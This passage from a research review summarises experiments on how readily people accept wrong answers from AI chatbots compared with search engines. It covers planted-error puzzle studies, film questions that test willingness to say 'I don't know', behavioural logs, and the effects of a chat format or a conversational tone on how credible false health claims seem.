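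The two tools differed in more than their format, which is the experiment's most serious limit. The search engine gave access to the live web, while the AI tool relied on the memory of a 2023 model. An AI user who doubted the figure for the 4Runner had no source to open and could only ask the same model again. Some participants who gave the AI tool lower reliability ratings complained about this. A tool that searched the web might have found the right figure, or might have cited a page that listed both. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gap came from the single fluent answer and how much from the missing sources. In a second experiment, accuracy on the hard choice about doubled when the researchers coloured doubtful figures red, which suggests that people can be prompted to ask again.

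### A false date and four physics problems

Other experiments with GPT-3.5 found the same weakness on different material. For *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023), a different team from the one that audited AI Overviews, recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They randomly assigned 48 people to use a copy of ChatGPT and 47 to use a copy of Google Search. In one task, participants checked three statements in a news article about the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. One statement, that the summit ran from 7 to 15 December, was false because it ended on 18 December.

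ChatGPT confirmed the false date when the researchers asked whether the statement was true, but it gave the right dates when they asked when the summit took place. As with the SUVs, a person who gave ChatGPT the task in its original wording risked an error that a plainer question would have avoided.

Of the 48 participants in the ChatGPT group, 70.8% marked the statement as true. This is close to an over-reliance rate but may understate it, because ChatGPT may have given some of them the right dates. On the full fact-checking task, the ChatGPT group scored 5.83 out of 10 and the Google group scored 8.37.

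In *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), Krupp, Steinert and colleagues gave 39 university students, most of them in physics, engineering or computing, 30 minutes to solve four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. They made sure that neither ChatGPT nor a search engine would directly produce the full solution, although both could give useful hints. The 27 students with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) averaged 1.04 points out of 12, and the 12 students with Google averaged 1.83. The ChatGPT users pasted in the problem unchanged in 42% of their queries, compared with 4% for the Google users, who mostly searched for formulas and calculations.

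Krupp and colleagues also asked the ChatGPT users to rate its replies as good, neutral or bad, and had two physicists mark the same replies. The physicists judged about 22% correct. Students rated 91% of the correct replies as good, but also 57% of the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, that is a sensitivity (d') of about 1.2 and a response bias (c) of about −0.8. The students had some ability to tell right replies from wrong ones, but they leaned strongly towards accepting both. (The two percentages fit the students' overall ratings only if the researchers left out the neutral ones. If the neutral ratings fell evenly on right and wrong replies, students rated about 40% of all wrong replies as good.)

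The comparison with Google is much weaker evidence than these ratings. Krupp and colleagues recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning students at random. All the ChatGPT users took part in person, but nine of the twelve Google users took part online. The researchers suspect that online participants made less effort, in which case the true gap would be larger. A student working at home might also have found other help, which would make the true gap smaller. Both groups failed most of the problems, so the scores are weak evidence of how either tool performs on tasks that people can manage.

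### Why the averages often come out equal

Xu and colleagues found no reliable difference in average scores between ChatGPT and Google, despite the gap in fact-checking. The scores for each task, out of 10, show why.

| Task | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Name the first woman in space and her age at the time | 10.00 | 8.19 |
| List five websites for booking a flight from Phoenix to Cincinnati | 9.81 | 9.74 |
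| Check three statements in a news article | 5.83 | 8.37 |
| Average | 8.55 | 8.77 |

Every ChatGPT user got full marks on the question about the first woman in space. Google's top result also contained the answer, but the article mentioned several names and some people copied the wrong one. ChatGPT's advantage on this question almost offset its disadvantage on the fact-checking task. Google would probably have won clearly if the study had used two fact-checking tasks and one simple question.

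The results also depend on the scoring. On the flight task, Google and ChatGPT users scored about the same when the researchers accepted any booking site. When the researchers accepted only links that led to flights on the right route, Google users scored 8.88 and ChatGPT users 5.00.

More generally, the average accuracy of people who use AI depends on how often the AI is wrong. If e is the share of questions that the AI tends to get wrong, then

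average accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy on the other questions + e × accuracy on the questions it gets wrong

In the SUV experiment, e was one in five. The formula gives AI users an average of about 86% and people with links about 92%. If only one question in twenty had been like the 4Runner choice, AI users would have averaged 92.9% and people with links 92.3%. A researcher who looked only at the averages would then have reported that the tools were equally good. Yet AI users would still have got more than half of the hard questions wrong. (The exact break-even point is uncertain, since the small advantage of AI users on the easy choices may be due to chance.)

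An average can therefore improve as models improve, even if people never get better at noticing errors. The largest comparison is consistent with this. In *A New Era of Online Search?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) tracked a representative sample of 1,526 Americans who used either ChatGPT or Google for practical search tasks. ChatGPT users were faster and more likely to find the correct solution, but they relied much less on original web sources.

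*How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Participants had to choose the best of three smartphones or theme parks according to set criteria. In this kind of task, an AI tool with correct facts helps people avoid the mistakes they make when they collect and compare figures themselves. It would help much less if it gave a wrong figure, because people who open few web sources have fewer chances to notice the error.

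Results are similar for an AI tool that searches the web and cites its sources. *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared one such tool, Microsoft's Bing Chat, with the ordinary Bing search engine on three types of task. Bing Chat reduced people's effort and improved their experience without making the results seem less credible. According to a review of earlier research in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people performed equally well with both tools but felt more successful with Bing Chat.

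The same review describes a comparison by Si and colleagues (2024) in which people checked claims with help from either ChatGPT or Wikipedia passages. ChatGPT users were faster and about as accurate overall, but their accuracy was lower when its explanation was wrong. This matches the pattern in the SUV experiment, except that the comparison here was with reliable text instead of links.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which tool helped them more. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT users did worse at fact-checking than Google users but rated the quality of their information higher, at 5.90 out of 7 against 4.62. Selker and Wu's *Generative AI's aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge* describes an experiment on product searches in which even people who were sceptical of AI found lists of search results slower and less compelling to work with. Kaiser and colleagues'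 participants preferred Google, although ChatGPT users were more often right.

Quiz accuracy can also miss part of what people learn. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer) randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) or Google. The ChatGPT users spent less mental effort, but their inquiry had less depth. In a newer experiment, *From Search to Dialogue* (Schätzle, Walenta and colleagues, 2026), 120 adults learned about everyday topics with both ChatGPT and Google. They had a better experience with ChatGPT and were more satisfied with it. People with a better experience replied "unknown" less often in a later quiz, which raised their scores. Fewer such replies are an improvement only if the tool has taught people the right answers, because "unknown" is a better reply than a wrong answer learned from the AI.

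### When links mislead

People with links achieved 93% on the 4Runner choice, but that figure overstates how safe link-based search is, because accurate pages about popular cars are easy to find. Health questions are harder, as Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) found in *Blending Queries and Conversations*. They gave 22 people a chatbot (GPT-3.5) and a Bing-based search engine side by side. The participants answered four yes-or-no questions, such as whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps with low back pain. The correct answers came from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

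People could choose their tools for each question. They were right in 20 of the 26 cases in which they used only the search engine (77%), 13 of the 17 in which they used only the chatbot (76%), and 21 of the 45 in which they used both (47%). They tended to use both on the questions they knew least about, so the lower accuracy does not show that combining the tools harms people. For the same reason, the similar results for search and chat are weak evidence that the tools are equally good.

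Before searching, participants were mostly guessing, and 56 of their 88 answers were right. Afterwards, 54 were right, but their average confidence had risen from about 2.5 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. They improved on the two questions whose correct answer was yes and got worse on the two whose correct answer was no.

On the traction question, the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 14%, even though 21 of the 22 participants had used the search engine for that question, alone or with the chatbot. After searching, most people answered yes to all four questions, which suggests that much of what they read, or how they read it, favoured the treatments.

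Links can also make false news more believable. Yazan and colleagues report that Aslett and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which people judged whether news stories were true. Searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. People with lower digital literacy were especially likely to find unreliable results. One plausible reason for the effect is that few reliable sites have covered a new false story yet, so a search turns up pages that repeat it, and readers may take the repetition for confirmation.

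Aslett and colleagues compared searching with not searching, without any AI, so their results are not evidence that links mislead people more than AI answers do. The results do undermine the assumption that people with a list of links will notice what an AI answer leaves out. People can notice a conflict only if the list includes a correct page, and they then have to choose that page over the others. In the NPR and NewsGuard test with foreign propaganda, chatbots did better than traditional search results, as one would expect for questions on which unreliable pages are common.

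### Results side by side

The table gives the result for AI users first and people with links second. Only the experiments with GPT-3.5, which had no web access, allow a comparison between questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. The figures for Bing Chat and the large ChatGPT experiment are averages over all questions.

| Study | Design | AI tool | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
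| Spatharioti and colleagues | 90 people, random assignment, choices between SUVs | GPT-3.5 | 95.3% / 92.3% correct (four easy choices) | 47% / 93% correct (4Runner choice); none of the 27 AI users who received a wrong answer chose correctly |
| Xu and colleagues | 95 people, random assignment, three search tasks | GPT-3.5 | 10 / 8.19 points out of 10 (first woman in space) | 5.83 / 8.37 points out of 10 (fact-checking) |
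| Krupp and colleagues | 39 students, groups recruited separately, physics problems | GPT-3.5 | Students rated 91% of right replies as good | Students rated 57% of wrong replies as good; total score 1.04 / 1.83 out of 12 |
| Mayerhofer and colleagues | 22 people who chose their own tool, health questions | GPT-3.5 | Average only: 76% / 77% correct | No separate figure |
| Kaiser and colleagues | 1,526 people, ChatGPT or Google, practical search tasks | ChatGPT | Average only: AI users more often correct | No separate figure |
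| Liang and colleagues | Three types of task with Bing Chat and with Bing | Bing Chat, with web search and citations | Average only: no difference in performance | No separate figure |

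## Experiments that plant wrong answers, with and without money at stake

In the SUV experiment, participants saw the error only if GPT-3.5 happened to make it. When researchers plant errors instead, they can assign right and wrong answers at random and change one condition at a time, such as how long people have to answer or how much they earn for a right answer.

### Reasoning puzzles with a faulty assistant

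Shaw and Nave tested their idea of cognitive surrender in three experiments with 1,372 people, after publicly registering their predictions. All three used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems, such as the widget puzzle, in which a wrong answer quickly comes to mind.

In Study 1, 359 people attempted the puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and 238 had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle and could use it freely or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Participants then typed in their own answers.

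People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.6 and a response bias (c) of about −1.1, meaning that participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones and leaned heavily towards accepting both. The physics students who rated ChatGPT's replies were about twice as sensitive and leaned slightly less towards accepting.

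The 79.8% covers only the replies that participants asked for. They opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles where the assistant was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong reply on about 42% of all such puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

The planted answer was also the one that many people give without help. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving that answer, so some participants who "followed" the assistant would have typed the same number anyway. The faulty assistant lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. If it made no difference when the chat stayed closed, the whole loss falls on the 52.8% of puzzles for which people opened it, which is about 27 right answers lost for every 100 wrong replies (14.3 ÷ 0.528). Participants followed about 80 of those 100 replies, so in roughly 53 cases they would have been wrong anyway. The assistant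 did less damage than the 80% figure suggests, although 27 lost answers in 100 is still a lot on puzzles that people can check in their heads.

Participants with the assistant also reported higher overall confidence, at 77.0% against 65.3% for people working alone. Their average accuracy was about 51%, because the gains from right replies and the losses from wrong ones nearly cancelled out. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by about 26 points with the assistant and 20 without it. People who received more wrong replies were not reliably less confident than the others.

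Participants who said they trusted AI opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong replies. Participants who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test followed fewer. Those who enjoy effortful thinking did better on the faulty puzzles, but mainly because they opened the chat less often. Once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting a wrong reply.

### A 30-second clock

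In Study 2, 485 people had access to the assistant on every puzzle but one, which they solved alone for comparison. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had unlimited time. The time limit lowered accuracy on the puzzle solved alone from 46.9% to 32.6%.

Time pressure did not make people more willing to accept wrong replies. Those who opened the chat followed 72.3% of its wrong answers under time pressure and 74.6% without it. Time pressure did make it harder to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across all three studies, participants rejected the wrong reply and answered correctly on 19.7% of the puzzles where they had received one, and rejected it but still answered wrongly on 7.1%. Under time pressure, the figures were 6.2% and 13.8%. People in a hurry may sense that a reply is wrong but not have time to work out the right answer, and an analysis of final accuracy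 alone would miss this.

Whether the assistant helped under time pressure depended on its accuracy. Shaw and Nave compared participants who opened the chat at least twice with those who used it once or never.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent users, assistant right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users, assistant wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| People who used it once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% |

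If the assistant is right half the time, frequent users average about 50% without time pressure and 42% with it. An assistant no better than chance didn't help people who had plenty of time, but it may have helped those in a hurry a little. The two groups chose their own habits, however, and may also have differed in ability.

### Reward and feedback

Study 3 had 450 online participants. Some received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others received no rewards or feedback. The table covers puzzles on which people opened the chat, with d' and c calculated from the two percentages.

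| | Followed right replies | Followed wrong replies | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 | −0.8 |

Participants rejected many more wrong replies and slightly fewer right ones, so their sensitivity improved and their bias hardly changed. A general warning might instead have made them reject more replies of both kinds. They seem to have improved by thinking harder about the puzzles, since accuracy on the puzzle that everyone attempted alone also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%.

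Even with reward and feedback, participants did worse with a faulty assistant than with none. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong, almost 19 points below their score alone. Without reward or feedback, the gap was about 12 points (30.7% against 42.4%). The gap may be larger for motivated people because they solve more puzzles on their own, and so have more right answers to lose. Both gaps are imprecise because each participant solved only one puzzle alone. Participants were about equally confident in individual answers whether the assistant had been right or wrong.

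Shaw and Nave gave money and feedback to the same people, so they cannot tell which helped. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* offers evidence on feedback alone. Participants answered two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with a language model, and then answered those five again. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. Only some participants received the correct answer after each conversation.

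With feedback, participants sided 67% of the time with a model that had always been right and 21% of the time with one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they sided with the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time, and the model's record made no reliable difference. Participants relied heavily on the model from the beginning and pulled back only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

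With an ordinary chatbot, feedback would probably not bring the rate as low as 21%. When a question has two options and the assistant has been wrong every time, a participant can do well by choosing the opposite of its recommendation. That strategy would fail with a chatbot that errs once in eleven answers. Most users also get no feedback.

### Film questions and the freedom to decline

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people's final answers were right, but not whether they would have preferred to say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on that choice, with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The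 researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, because a language model trained mostly on text would probably invent an answer. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

Participants could decline any question by leaving it blank or writing something like "I don't know". In Study 1a, people who worked alone declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers replaced it with recorded answers, three per question, and showed one at random to anyone who asked. Participants in that study declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

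In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence after each question. Among those with no money at stake, access to AI advice cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a scale of 100. People working alone were well calibrated on average, but with AI advice, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 66 points.

Valerio Capraro told IBM Think, a news site run by IBM, that participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether" instead of weighing a second opinion. The results support him. The published answer key accepts "white" for the uniform and "green" for the turtle in *Momo*, and two of the eighteen recorded answers named those colours. Someone who asked about all six questions and copied every answer could therefore have scored about 11% on average. The groups with AI advice and no money at stake scored about the same, 10%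 in Study 2 and 11% in Study 3, although people working alone got more than a quarter of the answers right.

Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on human advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own view towards the advisor's. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because in most of that research people formed an estimate before they got the advice, whereas many participants here had no idea what Monica drives and so had no view to defend.

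### Ten cents an answer

In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. If p is the chance that an answer is right, then

expected gain from answering = 10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

This is positive only when p is above 50%, so a participant who is less than 50% sure should decline. Study 3 reminded people of the rule before every question. The table gives the study's results per 100 questions, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

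| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27.8 | 40.5 | 31.7 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 10.5 | 87.8 | 1.7 |
| No AI, money at stake | 26.9 | 32.4 | 40.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 16.0 | 76.2 | 7.8 |

Money made participants with AI advice more accurate, but it did little to restore their willingness to decline questions. Under the payment rule, an average participant would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI advice and about 36 cents with it, which is most of the basic payment of 30 pence (about 40 cents). Participants could have avoided any loss by declining all six questions.

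Her choice makes more sense given what she believed. In Study 2, people with AI advice and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5%. Someone that confident would expect to gain almost 5 cents per question by answering. The payment rule rewards people for acting on their doubts, but the AI answers had removed most of those doubts. This is an inference from averages, and some participants will have been much less sure than others.

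Money seems to have helped partly by making people ask for advice less often. In Study 3, participants asked for it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions with money at stake and 5.3 without. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, as an AI Overview does, and money still raised accuracy from 7% to 14%, so some participants must have read the advice and rejected it. The rate of declining to answer rose only from 1% to 7%, compared with 39% for people with money at stake and no AI.

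The researchers had predicted that money would make people decline more, and that AI advice would weaken this effect. Studies 2, 3 and 4 did not confirm the second prediction. In Study 3, for example, money raised the rate of declining by 9 points without AI advice (from 31.7% to 40.7%) and by 6 points with it (from 1.7% to 7.8%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Measured in points, the effects of money and AI advice were roughly independent. Proportionally, the increase was much larger with AI advice, so any conclusion about how the two combine depends on the scale.

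### What questions chosen for failure can show

When an AI system is usually right, following it is often sensible, so it is hard to tell whether a user who stops writing "I don't know" has become careless or better informed. Marcoccia and colleagues removed this ambiguity by choosing questions that the model nearly always got wrong. The advice could not have made people better informed, so they must have written "I don't know" less often because they had an answer at hand, whatever its quality.

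They also argue that the drop cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but this does not follow, because participants didn't know that the tool was unreliable on these questions. Participants saw no feedback, and many had probably used chatbots that answer film questions correctly. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right nine times out of ten will reasonably stop writing "I don't know". The experiments show that people did not adjust to the quality of the advice, but people had very little information for judging that quality.

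The same choice of questions means the results can't be used to estimate how often AI answers mislead people in ordinary life. The researchers chose questions that one model got wrong close to 100% of the time. In July 2026 they put the questions to ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got Monica's vehicle, a Toyota Aygo, wrong, but they were often right on the other questions. Participants using one of these models might also have declined to answer less often, but many of their answers would have been correct. Nobody has tested whether the rate of declining falls as sharply when the advice is usually right. IBM Think notes that the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

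### Errors that people see before they choose

Participants in these experiments mostly did not learn how often the assistant failed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, by contrast, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions, then measured how much they wanted to use it. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

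Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under this rule people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so a bid is a fair measure of how much they expect from the tool.

Seeing more errors lowered the average bid to use the tool only slightly, from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. A person who was indifferent to risk and considered only the tool's success rate would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants therefore undervalued the tool far more when it had failed once in ten attempts than when it had failed five times. However, they had to write the instructions themselves, and may have doubted their own ability as much as the tool's.

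Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage, because a tool that fails at something simple looks less predictable. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference within the range of chance. In an unplanned analysis, they found a larger gap after five errors among people who seldom read or watch anything about AI. If the main finding holds for chatbots, a user who catches a mistake about a simple fact will not become much warier than one who catches a mistake about an obscure fact. The experiment measured what people would pay before using the tool, not whether they would spot an error in its output.

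### What over-reliance looks like on the screen

All of these measures are outcomes or ratings. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did while they worked. They gave 77 people, recruited from two universities, a chatbot built on GPT-4 and three kinds of task, with 15 minutes for each attempt. A browser extension logged mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

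| Task | Planted errors | How people could notice them |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items for survival on the Moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking with plausible reasons | Common sense |
| Summarise a 700-word scientific article | 11 altered facts | Comparing with the article |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong ticket prices | Searching the web |

For the article and trip tasks, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. For the ranking task, it was how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it. The researchers split the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar segments, and looked for groups that correlated with high or low scores.

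In the trip task, people who over-relied pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unedited. People who relied less pasted one to three times a minute and often edited the text. In the article and trip tasks, people with low over-reliance scores tended to begin by scrolling through the task page without using the chatbot. In the ranking task, people with high scores switched between the chatbot and the form for almost every item, while people with low scores read the chatbot's reply and then ranked the items in one go. People with high scores were also more likely to ask for the finished list, whereas one person with a low score asked the chatbot what conditions on the Moon were like and worked out the order herself.

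Logs like these could help separate offloading from surrender, which Shaw and Nave infer from the final answer alone. Someone who asks about the Moon and then ranks the items themselves seems to be offloading, while someone who copies the list seems to be surrendering, even if both rankings are equally bad.

Copying and pasting is weaker evidence than it seems. When the score counts planted errors in the final text, a person who pastes a paragraph containing three errors and leaves it alone gets all three by definition, so the copying does little to explain why the person kept the errors. Reading the task first is more informative because it happens before any error appears. But it may only mark people who were more careful or interested to begin with, since Liu and colleagues did not assign anyone to read first. Some of the groups are also tiny, with only nine participants in the one that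 hesitated, asked the chatbot a question and then accepted its wrong answer.

Participants also had little chance to recover from the chatbot's errors. In the article task, the chatbot had instructions to defend its errors, so a participant who asked "Are you sure?" received another plausible justification. The researchers set the difficulty so that people would need the chatbot's help to finish in time.

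### Why acceptance rates vary so widely

The results so far give very different impressions of how often people accept a wrong answer. The table compares some of them.

| Experiment | What the percentage counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | People who received a wrong answer about the 4Runner and followed it | 100% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Wrong replies followed, out of those that people asked for | 80% |
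| Shaw and Nave, Study 3, reward and feedback | Wrong replies followed, out of those that people asked for | 58% |
| Krupp and colleagues | Wrong physics replies that students rated as good | 57% |
| *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, no feedback | Times people sided with a model that had always been wrong | 48% |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Wrong replies followed, out of all puzzles with a faulty assistant | 42% |
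| *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, feedback | Times people sided with a model that had always been wrong | 21% |

Much of the spread comes from how the results are counted. Study 1 of Shaw and Nave appears twice, at 80% and at 42%, for the same people and puzzles. Counting right answers lost because of the assistant would give a third figure, about 14 in 100. The percentages for wrong replies that people asked for leave out everyone who never opened the chat, and in Study 2 about a third of participants used it once or never. These people tended to trust AI less, so a designer who shows the answer to everyone can't assume that they would follow it at the same rate.

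The answer format also affects how often people match a wrong answer by chance. On a question with two options, someone who ignores the model and guesses will agree with it half the time, so 48% agreement is not evidence of strong deference. When people type in a number, as in the puzzles, they seldom match a wrong answer by accident unless it is the tempting one. If people can decline to answer, some who would have guessed are not counted.

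People also differ in what they know before they see the answer. Hardly anyone remembers the cargo space of a 4Runner, so participants given a wrong figure had no knowledge that would make them doubt it. By contrast, a reasoning puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer, and the physics students had studied related problems. If people's acceptance of wrong answers depends this much on the question, a rate measured on car specifications is a poor guide to the rate for medical symptoms, and an average over several kinds of question would hide the difference.

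Reward and feedback account for some of the rest, and this comparison is sounder because researchers varied them within one experiment. In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, adding reward and feedback lowered the rate from 80% to 58% while the puzzles, model and wording stayed the same. The 10-cent stakes on the film questions had a smaller effect, perhaps because participants never found out which answers had cost them money.

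Comparing two experiments properly requires knowing how often people consulted the AI, how often they followed its right and wrong answers, and how accurate they were without it. Shaw and Nave report all of these, so we can calculate that their 80% corresponds to about 27 right answers lost for every 100 wrong replies from the AI, counting answers people would otherwise have given. We can't do the same calculation for the SUV experiment, because nobody chose between the vehicles without a tool.

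## Experiments on conversational tone, warmth and length

People can encounter the same wrong fact in an encyclopedia entry, in a chat message that appears word by word, or in a synthetic voice. Several experiments have tested whether delivery alone changes what people believe by keeping the facts of an answer fixed and varying its format, tone or length.

If tone, warmth or length only makes readers believe every answer more (a shift in response bias), a designer can counter it with anything that makes them more cautious overall, such as a shorter reply. If it makes readers worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (lower sensitivity), the designer needs something that points to the wrong answers. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if participants see both right and wrong answers.

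### Chat, voice and plain text

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) gave 556 people in the UK answers to six general questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a Wikipedia page, a video of ChatGPT typing the answers, or a video of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, speaking them. The wording was the same in all three. For each participant, three answers were accurate and three contained two to four errors. Some errors required knowledge to spot, but others were contradictions, such as advising a person who meets a wolf to make loud noises so as not to be noticed.

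Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. They rated accurate answers higher overall, but the gap between accurate and faulty answers was smaller with the voice than with the encyclopedia. A second experiment with 666 people and four of the questions found the same. The gap with the typed chat fell in between, and was reliably smaller than with the encyclopedia only in the second experiment. These effects are small. After setting aside the other factors, the interaction between format and accuracy explained about 3% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 2% in the second.

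Removing the brand names in the second experiment made no difference, so the effect does not depend on the reputation of ChatGPT or Alexa. Participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source in general, yet they found particular answers more credible when an assistant delivered them. Surveys of general trust in chatbots may therefore underestimate how readily people believe a chatbot's answers.

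In the first experiment, 44 of the 600 people recruited said they had looked up facts online, as did 50 of 716 in the second, with no reliable difference between formats. Anderl and colleagues left these people out of the analysis, so the results describe people who relied on their own judgment.

A newer experiment found a larger effect with health advice. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 Polish-speaking participants four short texts in the form of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. According to a fact-checking service, two texts were true, including one explaining that vitamin C does not prevent infections, and two were false, including one claiming that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated the credibility of each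 text from 1 to 5.

| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The chat format made false texts more credible, by about 0.45 standard deviations, and left ratings of true texts almost unchanged, although those ratings were near the middle of the scale and had room to rise. Participants lost about half of their ability to separate true from false, and they also became more accepting of false claims. Averaged over all four texts, credibility did not differ reliably between the article and the chat.

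The forum post made the false texts seem even more credible than the AI chat did, although forum posts are presented as written by people. Something about conversation or community may therefore matter more than the AI. But the formats differed in other ways. The forum page had voting buttons and a username that suggested health expertise, while the article had a photograph. The result may also depend on the particular claims, because there were only two true and two false texts. The researchers note that one of the true texts, on warm foot baths for fever, rests on limited evidence. How often people used language models was unrelated to how credible they found the false chat texts.

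Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found the effect with still images, so it does not require a reply that types itself out. But it may require some visible sign of a conversation. Anderl and colleagues cite a study by Huschens and colleagues in which participants found Wikipedia, ChatGPT and raw text equally credible when the ChatGPT version looked less like a chat.

Conversation can also make people more alert to missing information. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant after receiving information about it in a conversation or a Yelp-style listing. Some versions left out the restaurant's letter grade. People mentioned the missing grade more often after the conversation than after the listing, and more often still if the conversation included a pause. People probably wonder why a question went unanswered,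 but they have no such reason to wonder when a chatbot invents a grade.

### What a conversational manner changes

Liao and Sundar (2026) tested the effect of a chatbot's conversational style more directly in *Chat but Verify*. They told 477 online participants they were helping test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who received the more conversational replies trusted the assistant more.

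Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgments and cannot detect emotions. On their account, people trusted the assistant more when it seemed less like a machine, which conflicts with the idea that people defer to a machine because it seems more objective than a person.

The cause of this effect is less certain than the effect itself. In an earlier conference presentation of the same experiment, Liao and Sundar attributed the extra trust to social presence, the feeling of dealing with another being. Anderl and colleagues also measured social presence, which their participants rated on a seven-point scale at 3.7 for the typed chat, 3.4 for the voice and 2.5 for the encyclopedia. Participants who felt it more strongly found the answers more credible. But the researchers did not vary social presence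 separately from the format, so it may accompany the effect without causing it.

Every reply in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false, so the experiment cannot show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling true replies from false ones or more trusting of all replies. A friendly assistant might have made sound advice more believable by the same amount. The Polish experiment suggests otherwise, since the chat format made only the false texts more believable. However, that experiment compared a chat with an article, not a friendlier chat with a cooler one.

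Liao and Sundar also tested a tool for checking the replies, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State news article. Some participants had no tool, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that let them check whether evidence supported the reply. Clicking it was optional for some of them and required for the others before they could go on. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so, and the rest never saw the evidence.

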